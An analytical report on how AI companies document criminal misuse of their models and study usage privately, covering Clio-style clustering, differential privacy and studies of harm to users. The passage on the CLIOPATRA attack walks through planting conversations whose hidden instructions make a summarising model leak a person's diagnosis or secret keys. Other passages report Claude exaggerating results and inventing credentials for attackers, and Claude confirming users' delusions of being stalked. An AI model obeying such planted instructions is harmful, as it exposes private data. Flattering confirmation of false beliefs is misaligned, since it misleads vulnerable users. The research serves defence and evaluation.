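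Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different crimes. An influence operation needs an audience, and AI does not automatically provide one. In one case from OpenAI's February report, someone generated seven tweets with one prompt, and different X accounts posted six of them. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827, had 57. Six posts are a small sample, and their wording differed, but the size of the account seems to have mattered much more than the use of AI to write the text. Anthropic likewise found that most of the influence content it discovered attracted little or no genuine engagement.

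Hacking depends on skilled labour, which AI can supply. Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its report needed an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and other familiar weaknesses, but AI did work that would once have required a team. An attack can therefore be largely automated and still consist of old methods made faster.

The dispute is about whether the extra speed changes who can carry out a serious attack, and Anthropic argues that it does. It describes one French-speaking hacktivist who, while using Claude, breached at least 14 of 42 organisations and built a search engine for exposing the personal details of people linked to a political movement. A sceptic could reply that nobody knows how many of the 14 this person would have breached without AI. Anthropic defines "uplift" as the additional harm that AI makes possible, but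 its case studies have no comparison group. Its claim is plausible given how much one person did, but the size of the uplift is a judgement by Anthropic's investigators.

"Autonomous" can also mean several things. Anthropic places GTG-20006 in the middle of its range of autonomy because a person chose each target while Claude carried out much of the work. Some of the group's scheduled jobs, such as copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran without human involvement. In other operations, agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic says more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, since people directed every step of several of the most serious breaches.

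Google's November case has the same difficulty. The attackers' system compared software before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed and attacked machines that had not installed it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. But Mancini (2026), in The Hill, describes Google's threat level as one where AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. The accounts are compatible if people set the system up and then left it alone. A configuration file had instructions for where to enter the access keys for AI services, so someone had to at least enter those keys.

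### The November 2025 report and its critics

Anthropic's claims about AI autonomy had already met resistance in November 2025, when it described an espionage campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of important decisions.

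Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Without them, defenders could not search their systems for the attackers, and outsiders could not compare the campaign with others they knew about. Beaumont also thought existing defences would probably catch the attack, since the group relied largely on open-source tools. Other researchers doubted that attackers could get such reliable work out of a model that often frustrated legitimate users. The report gave this doubt some support, since it said Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented credentials.

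There are reasonable arguments for leaving indicators out. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could receive sensitive details privately. Publishing an address can also alert attackers that investigators have found it, and a group using common tools may leave few distinctive traces. But these arguments don't help an outsider judge whether the account is accurate, and Anthropic could have published some of the less sensitive indicators.

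Its 2026 report partly meets the objection. It includes IP addresses that attackers used, domains they controlled and, for a network of fraudulent dating apps, the technical names of two of the apps. It also names seven pieces of malware and exploit software for GTG-20006. Microsoft's earlier report on the hotel attacks is a good example of what the critics wanted. It lists four domains, six IP addresses and two file fingerprints, with the date each first appeared, and provides searches that customers can run on their own systems.

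Indicators of compromise address the complaint that nobody could verify the attack, but they do little to show how much of it AI carried out, because a malicious server has the same address whether a person or an agent set it up. To check a figure such as 80 to 90% for AI's share, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic divided the operation into tasks and whether a person or AI performed each one. Redacted logs with timestamps would help, as would letting an independent investigator examine the originals.

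### Selection and commercial interest

Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were the "most notable and novel" it had found, and says that they are not typical. The report's statement that AI carried out or coordinated a majority of the operations may therefore not hold for attacks in general. If investigators favoured cases with striking uses of AI, they could find such a majority even if ordinary attackers rarely used AI this way. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is broader, but it too includes only people the company caught.

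A series of reports has the same problem. If a company describes more autonomous attacks in 2026 than in 2025, better detection (as with the 832 accounts) and growing interest in such cases may each explain part of the rise. The evidence for a real increase is stronger when companies with different kinds of records see it. Google's November report is useful here because its analysts could examine code and victim data on one of the attackers' servers, as well as what people typed into Gemini.

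The publishers also have products to sell. Google used its November findings to promote a security service built around Gemini, and Microsoft explains in its report how its Defender products detect the hotel attackers. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of a rival copying its model's abilities, none of the misuse involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This could mean that the safeguards work or that Anthropic missed some misuse, and readers cannot tell which.

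In its report, Anthropic also accuses several competitors of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The figure comes from Anthropic's own logs and needs outside confirmation, because Anthropic has an interest in how the public and governments see its Chinese rivals. That interest does not make the accusation false, and the report also includes much that is awkward for Anthropic, such as long descriptions of Claude helping criminals break into companies.

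Even an honest company can misread its logs. For a month, the French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen API keys, the credentials that customers' software uses to reach Claude, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners, so the activity would at first have appeared to come from innocent customers.

Threat-intelligence reports are most practical for outsiders to check when the operation has to deal with the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers whom the institute presented as affiliates say they were not. Their statements support OpenAI's description of the institute, but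 only OpenAI holds the evidence that its promoters were using ChatGPT from Russia.

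## How can millions of conversations be studied without anyone reading them?

Threat-intelligence reports cover the cases investigators found most striking, so they reveal little about ordinary use. A company that wants to know what people usually ask its model needs a sample of all its conversations, most of which are private and have nothing to do with misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have a language model read the sample and show their researchers only the results for large groups. Anthropic's tool builds its categories from the conversations themselves, whereas OpenAI sorts messages into categories that researchers wrote in advance.

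### How Anthropic Insights works

*Clio* describes Anthropic's tool, which was also called Clio until August 2026. Suppose Marta runs a bakery called Hilltop Loaves in the Welsh town of Brecon. She is two months behind on her rent and asks Claude to write to her landlord, Mr Pugh, to ask for more time.

The tool starts with a random sample. Researchers can sample conversations, which gives each one an equal chance of being chosen, or sample Claude's replies and use the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations. To narrow the sample, they can have Claude answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns an election.

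Suppose the sample includes Marta's conversation. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about it, which Anthropic calls facets. Some facets call for a number or a set option, such as the language of the conversation. Others are open, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" For these, Anthropic's prompt limits Claude to two sentences and rules out names, places and all other proper nouns. Claude might write that the user wants a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay a bakery's overdue rent. This answer omits the names Hilltop Loaves, Brecon and Mr Pugh but still includes Marta's trade and her debt.

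A separate model then turns each open answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates for its meaning. Answers that mean similar things get similar numbers, even if they share few words. Marta's answer would be close to a request for a payment plan with a letting agent and far from a request to fix some code.

Next, the tool groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means, where *k* is the number of groups and the researchers choose it beforehand. The algorithm picks *k* starting points as centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This tends to make the following total small, where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and *c*ᵢ is the centre of its group:

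Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²

The process is easy to follow by hand when each answer is one number instead of 768. Suppose four answers are at 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the two centres start at 1 and 2. In the first round, the answer at 1 stays alone and the other three join the second centre, which moves to their average, 7. The answer at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that.

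Anthropic may use thousands of groups, which it calls clusters. It does not publish the exact values of *k* because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 random answers from it and the 50 nearest answers outside it, which help Claude identify what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words. Marta's cluster might be named "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs" and contain 640 conversations. Claude also groups the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down.

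The tool then drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, though Anthropic now merges some small ones instead. Finally, Claude rates each description for privacy from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (contains nothing identifying), and the tool removes any that score 1 or 2. A score of 3 allows details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. A researcher would see the name and description of Marta's cluster, its size and perhaps the share of conversations in Welsh, but not her letter or even Claude's summary of it.

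All this is cheap. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, nearly all of it for answering the facets.

### How Anthropic tested it in 2024

To test the tool, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. The tool assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Anthropic suspects that Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations.

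The test was easier than real use, partly because the tool had the list of correct topics when it assigned its clusters to them. When it had to invent its own headings, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technology troubleshooting. Real conversations are probably also messier than the ones Claude wrote to fit a topic. Anthropic's staff checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of which its safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. In most of the errors, the summary of a long conversation left out some of the user's requests.

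Anthropic checked 5,000 real conversations for private information at three stages, and found it in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But the auditor was the same Claude-based rating system that the tool uses to remove unsafe descriptions, so the audit could not reveal private information that this system fails to recognise. Anthropic tested the auditor separately on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. The invented details included names and addresses, which are easier to recognise than harmless-looking facts that together identify someone.

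### Finding abuse and classifier errors

When Anthropic uses the tool for safety, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, they can read the conversations in it.

In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found people reselling access to Claude. Software that looks for repeated text would have missed some of these operations because the wording varied, but the embeddings were still close together.

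The tool is also useful when Anthropic does not know what to look for. After Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic clustered a large sample of sessions that used this ability and used the results to adjust its safeguards. It did the same with conversations about American politics before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign work that its policy prohibited, such as writing promotional material.

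To look for mistakes in its misuse classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. It then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures largely agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the clusters where they differed revealed both false positives and false negatives.

The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and harmless programming questions related to security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes and no constraints.

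Reviewers can find missed misuse with less work by starting where the two measures disagree than by reading random unflagged conversations. A disagreement doesn't prove that the classifier is wrong. The ratings are Claude's opinions, although they correlated well with those of Anthropic's staff on 200 conversations (0.84).

Clustering is a poor way to find rare misuse, even when it is serious. If one conversation in a million included a request for help with a nerve agent, k-means would put it in the nearest large cluster, perhaps one about chemistry homework. The cluster's description would probably not mention the request.

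### What the clusters cannot measure

In August 2026 Anthropic published guidance on reading the tool's results, which it had written for outside researchers in a pilot programme. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question can lead Claude to report something that isn't there. If a facet asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, including those where it behaved well. In another of Anthropic's examples, a facet asks about users' attitudes to running, and someone who asked for book recommendations might be recorded as disliking running because they seem to prefer sitting still. Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, or by first selecting conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

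The descriptions can also make behaviour sound worse than it was. Anthropic designed the prompts to surface harmful behaviour, and one of them tells Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe it. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can therefore label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A description may reflect the worst conversations in a cluster more than the typical ones.

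Cluster sizes don't reliably measure prevalence because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Suppose 4% of conversations involve users disputing Claude's answers. One run might group them all in one cluster, while another might split them into "correct the assistant's mistakes" at 2.5% and "express frustration with answers" at 1.5%. Someone comparing the two runs could think disputes had fallen by more than a third. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with fixed categories and using open clusters to understand what each category contains.

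Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. When staff checked 5,904 assignments in 2024, about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

That 3% figure, like the 94%, applies only to the topics of conversations. Anthropic never validated facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, and it warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for them. This is a serious gap for safety research, which often depends on these judgements. It is much easier to tell that a conversation is about divorce than whether the advice was manipulative or the user felt worse afterwards.

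Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that researchers will struggle to notice because the privacy protections prevent them from reading the conversations. They can first try the question on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that they can read in full. But some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual.

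### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI avoids some of these problems by choosing the categories in advance. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, classified one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations. No one on the team saw the content of users' messages, according to the HBS AI Institute.

OpenAI has since used the same categories for Signals, a regularly updated set of public statistics. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, one language model removes personal details from a message, and OpenAI separates the text from the user's account. Another model then reads the message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and chooses from a list of labels.

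Marta's request would probably get the label "likely part of work". It would count as "doing", rather than "asking" or "expressing", because she wants ChatGPT to produce something. The model might choose "personal writing or communication" from 24 detailed topics, and OpenAI reports that topic under the broader heading "Writing". The message would add one to each of these totals, and no description of it would remain.

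OpenAI checked the labels against human judgements on WildChat conversations. Fixed labels let researchers compare one month with the next, since "Writing" has the same definition in both. They also reduce the chance that a model's descriptions will include opinion. However, they cannot reveal a kind of use that nobody thought to list. A phishing email would get much the same topic label as Marta's letter, because the published topics describe the type of task and not whether it is harmful.

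The sample is also poorly suited to studying misuse. OpenAI leaves out deleted conversations, users who opted out of training, users who say they are under 18, and accounts it has banned or deactivated. These exclusions make sense for privacy and for a study of ordinary use, but they remove many of the people a safety researcher would most want to know about. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the data to September 2026, also excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex.

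For the 2025 study, the researchers also used a "data clean room", a secure environment that accepts only pre-approved queries. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that the clean room returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. This protects people in much the same way as Anthropic's minimum cluster sizes, and both protections are weaker if somebody can fill a group with fake users.

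### An attack on aggregate summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how such an attack could work on a copy of Anthropic's tool that they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat. The attacker tried to find out what disease a particular person had discussed, knowing only their age, gender and one symptom.

Suppose the tool drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker plants 49 that mention the target's age, gender and symptom, so that they will probably cluster with the target's real conversation. If the real conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the tool keeps it. Otherwise, the tool drops it.

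The attacker also hides instructions in the planted conversations, a technique known as prompt injection. One instruction tells the model that answers the facets to copy the text instead of rephrasing it. Another tells the model that describes the cluster to include the patient's disease. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the target's details and finds the diagnosis.

Annamalai and colleagues tried this on 100 targets with different models running the tool. A language model that guessed the disease from the age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. They also tested a version of the attack that gave an answer only when it found a matching description.

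| Models running the tool | Correct diagnoses, best attack | Targets for whom the cautious attack gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The headline figure of 65% therefore comes from Qwen models, which Anthropic did not design the prompts for. These tests also used samples of only about 1,000 conversations. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious attack worked on 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. In a larger sample, the target's conversation is more likely to end up in a different cluster from the planted ones.

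Across the four model families, the privacy auditor approved all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them a perfect 5. Its rationale was that age, gender and a common illness do not identify anyone. This is consistent with its scale, since thousands of people may fit such a description. But an attacker who already knows whom they are looking for does not need the description to identify that person. Anthropic's 2026 definition of a privacy harm includes learning that a particular person has a serious illness, so the auditor's scale does not cover everything Anthropic now wants to prevent.

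Anthropic considers the attack possible in principle but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes the dates a study covers only afterwards, so attackers would not know when to plant conversations. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to end up in the random sample, and staff read every description before Anthropic shares it with outside researchers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers or their acquaintances could know about a study in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude millions of messages. They also built a version that disguises the leak as a request to write a paper about Covid-19 and the disease, which a human reviewer would have little reason to question.

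Anthropic has the better argument about attacks on a chosen person, because the target's own conversation must be in the sample and planting more fakes doesn't make that more likely. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000 (a hypothetical figure), a 2% success rate would become one in 50,000. The attacker would also need to plant about 49,000 conversations for 49 to be drawn. But an attacker who didn't care whose secrets they found could try many targets at once, and a stolen access key is useful whoever owns it. In a separate test with Claude models, the attack extracted 56 of 100 secret access keys from invented coding conversations.

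Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar tools at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable, but did not test them. An attacker could use fake accounts to push a group past OpenAI's minimum of 100 users. Fixed labels would at least prevent the model from writing out a diagnosis. OpenAI also prompts its classifier to ignore any instructions in the conversation.

### Differential privacy

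Even without fake conversations, exact totals can reveal a single record. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. The tool hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results, with a mathematical limit on what they can reveal about any one record. Imagine running an analysis twice, once with Marta's conversation and once without it. Because of the noise, each run could produce many different results. The analysis is differentially private if every result is about as likely with her conversation as without it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition, in which *x* and *x′* are any two datasets that differ by one record, *M* is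 the analysis and *E* is any set of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where it fails. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including Marta's conversation can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 2 the limit is 7.4 times, and at ε = 25 it is about 72 billion times, which is hardly a limit. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Marta's conversation is in the data, the published results could raise that to at most 45% at ε = 2.

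The noise added to a count can be a random number that is usually small. If Marta's cluster has 640 conversations including hers and 639 without it, a published figure of 642 does not show whether hers was there. The same noise would make a count of three almost useless, so differential privacy hinders research most when the behaviour being studied is rare.

OpenAI uses this method for Signals, with ε = 2. According to version 1.0 of the documentation, each message can affect up to 21 of the published breakdowns, and can count as up to 1.5 messages in each because OpenAI weights its sample. The greatest possible effect of one message on all the breakdowns together is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.87, and OpenAI bases the amount of noise on that figure. OpenAI analyses only a random sample of 100,000 messages a month, so most messages don't affect the results, and it can add less noise for the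 same guarantee.

OpenAI's plain-language explanation says that any one person's presence or absence makes no meaningful difference, but its technical documentation guarantees this only for single messages. When δ is zero, the limit for ten messages from one person is ten times as high, so ε = 2 becomes ε = 20. Someone who discusses an illness with ChatGPT every day therefore has a much weaker guarantee than someone who mentions it once.

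Adding noise to a written description is harder than adding it to a count, which is one reason Anthropic gave for not using differential privacy in its tool. Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, avoids the problem by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the descriptions. It first finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that seem too small. For each sampled conversation, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and passes only the most common keywords to another model, which writes the description.

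Each noisy step uses part of the total ε, but writing the description uses none, because processing a differentially private result cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified, non-private copy of Anthropic's tool to measure how many it kept. The totals below include the ε used to build the keyword list.

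| Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The strictest setting lost almost all the topics, even though it allowed a higher ε than OpenAI uses for its counts. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. The descriptions also became vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the ordinary tool produced "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

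When a language model compared the descriptions, it still chose Urania's 62 to 70% of the time. Google researchers cite this result in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), which presents Urania as a way to study users' prompts. But Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail, and the model rated both kinds of description very low when it scored them separately. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer differentially private system, also points out that most earlier methods count one attribute at a time, so they can report topics and languages but not how topics differ between languages.

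There is still little evidence that Urania protects people better in practice than the non-private tool. Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in a set of 100, using a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private tool, so their attack was too weak to show much difference between the two.

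Annamalai and colleagues' attack was a harder test. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were right, depending on the model. Against the copy of Anthropic's tool, all of them were right. The noise sometimes added a disease to the description that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer trust it. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58 to 100% of the time. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both Urania and the attack, so this is not an independent test of Urania.

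Urania's guarantee, like OpenAI's, applies to a single record, which in Urania is one conversation. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations at once as an open problem.

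## What have usage studies found about harm to users?

Anthropic and OpenAI have used automated analysis of this kind to estimate how often conversations with their models may harm users. The rates are low, but the services have so many users that a low rate can mean hundreds of thousands of people. The rates are also hard to interpret, because a conversation usually contains signs of harm rather than the harm itself.

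### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment", which happens when talking to an AI makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judge or act against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mostly measures "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could have this effect. Anthropic gives the example of someone who fears they have a rare disease because of some general symptoms. The potential is "none" if Claude replies that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if Claude simply confirms the diagnosis.

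A small model first filtered out conversations where this kind of harm was unlikely, like purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and actions in about 1 in 6,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

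In one cluster, users suspected relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies of stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude rarely introduced the false belief. More often, users asked it to confirm their suspicions and then built on its confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs of a regretted or misguided action. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell Claude about it.

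The severity ratings are the study's main weakness. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate conversation rated "severe" counts as close agreement. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If Claude rated one in ten of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the estimate instead. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as precise.

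In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Companies can use such ratings in training, so the team also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during a new model's training. On 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, its scores did little to encourage or discourage them.

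Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Claude may not have become worse. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations were disempowering and 300 were complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminated those complaints, the disempowering share would rise from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of disempowering conversations stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations, including users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, and say they cannot separate them.

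### Psychosis, suicidal planning and emotional reliance

The most widely quoted estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belonged to more than one group.

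That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of that total, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

These totals depend heavily on small errors in the classifier. Let *t* be the true share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, *s* the share of those users whom the classifier catches, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share it flags altogether, *m*, is then:

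*m* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*), so *t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The table takes 0.07% as the share the classifier flagged and tries some invented error rates.

| Affected users caught (*s*) | Other users wrongly flagged (*f*) | True number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 560,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 480,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 2,000 | 160,000 |
| 50% | None | 1,120,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 320,000 |

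A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of unaffected users could more than triple the apparent number of affected users. OpenAI acknowledges the problem but did not publish error rates alongside its estimates, so readers cannot correct for the errors.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. In production traffic, replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines became 65% less common. On deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. Across all three areas, the clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time. All these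 figures rate ChatGPT's replies, which can follow the guidelines without helping the user.

### Emotional use, in logs and in a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined usage data with an experiment. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. They focused on people who used voice mode, and 4,076 users also answered a survey.

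Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, while a few did so in more than half their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group. The team also followed heavy users for up to three months. Emotional use changed little for most of them, but it increased for a few and decreased for a few others.

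For the experiment, 2,539 people agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use.

When the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear evidence that it produced more emotional cues than text. The logs alone might have suggested that talking aloud to a chatbot makes people emotional, because most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text in an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 real conversations. The researchers' explanation is that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. For the same amount of use, participants with either voice reported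 less loneliness and less dependence than those using text.

The finding that received most attention was that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and socialised less. The researchers did not randomly assign how long people used it, so this finding is a correlation. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use ChatGPT more. The link between use and falling socialisation was modest, with a correlation of −0.22, so use accounts for about 5% of the variation between participants.

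On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT was the reason. Phang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the trial's reliance on self-reports and the possibility that 28 days is too short. More than 60% of the people recruited did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

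### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent can harm its user more directly, for example by deleting their files. The usual protection is to have the user approve each action, and Anthropic has studied how well this works in Claude Code.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic took this as evidence that experienced users were still watching and stepped in when something went wrong.

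The same study sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's API. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements from the requests alone, which did not show whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether somebody checked the result later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Users may be careless, or nearly all the requests may be harmless. To help tell which, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode,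 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which it was about to turn on by default. Still, the test with the planted command is good evidence that people stop reading requests when they get too many.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the systems may have flagged the two modes at different rates. If they flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto-mode sessions, for example, such harm would be found in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto-mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Users also chose which mode to work in, and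 may have chosen differently for risky projects.

### What a log leaves out

A conversation log doesn't show what the user does afterward. Someone whose fears Claude confirmed might see a doctor the next day or break off contact with their family, and Anthropic would learn of either only if the person mentioned it later.

A log also cannot show what would have happened without the AI. A person who tells ChatGPT that aircraft are stealing their thoughts may have believed it for years. The chatbot could have strengthened the belief, weakened it or had no effect, and OpenAI's 0.07% would include the person in every case. The rate could even rise if people in distress found the chatbot helpful and came back more often.

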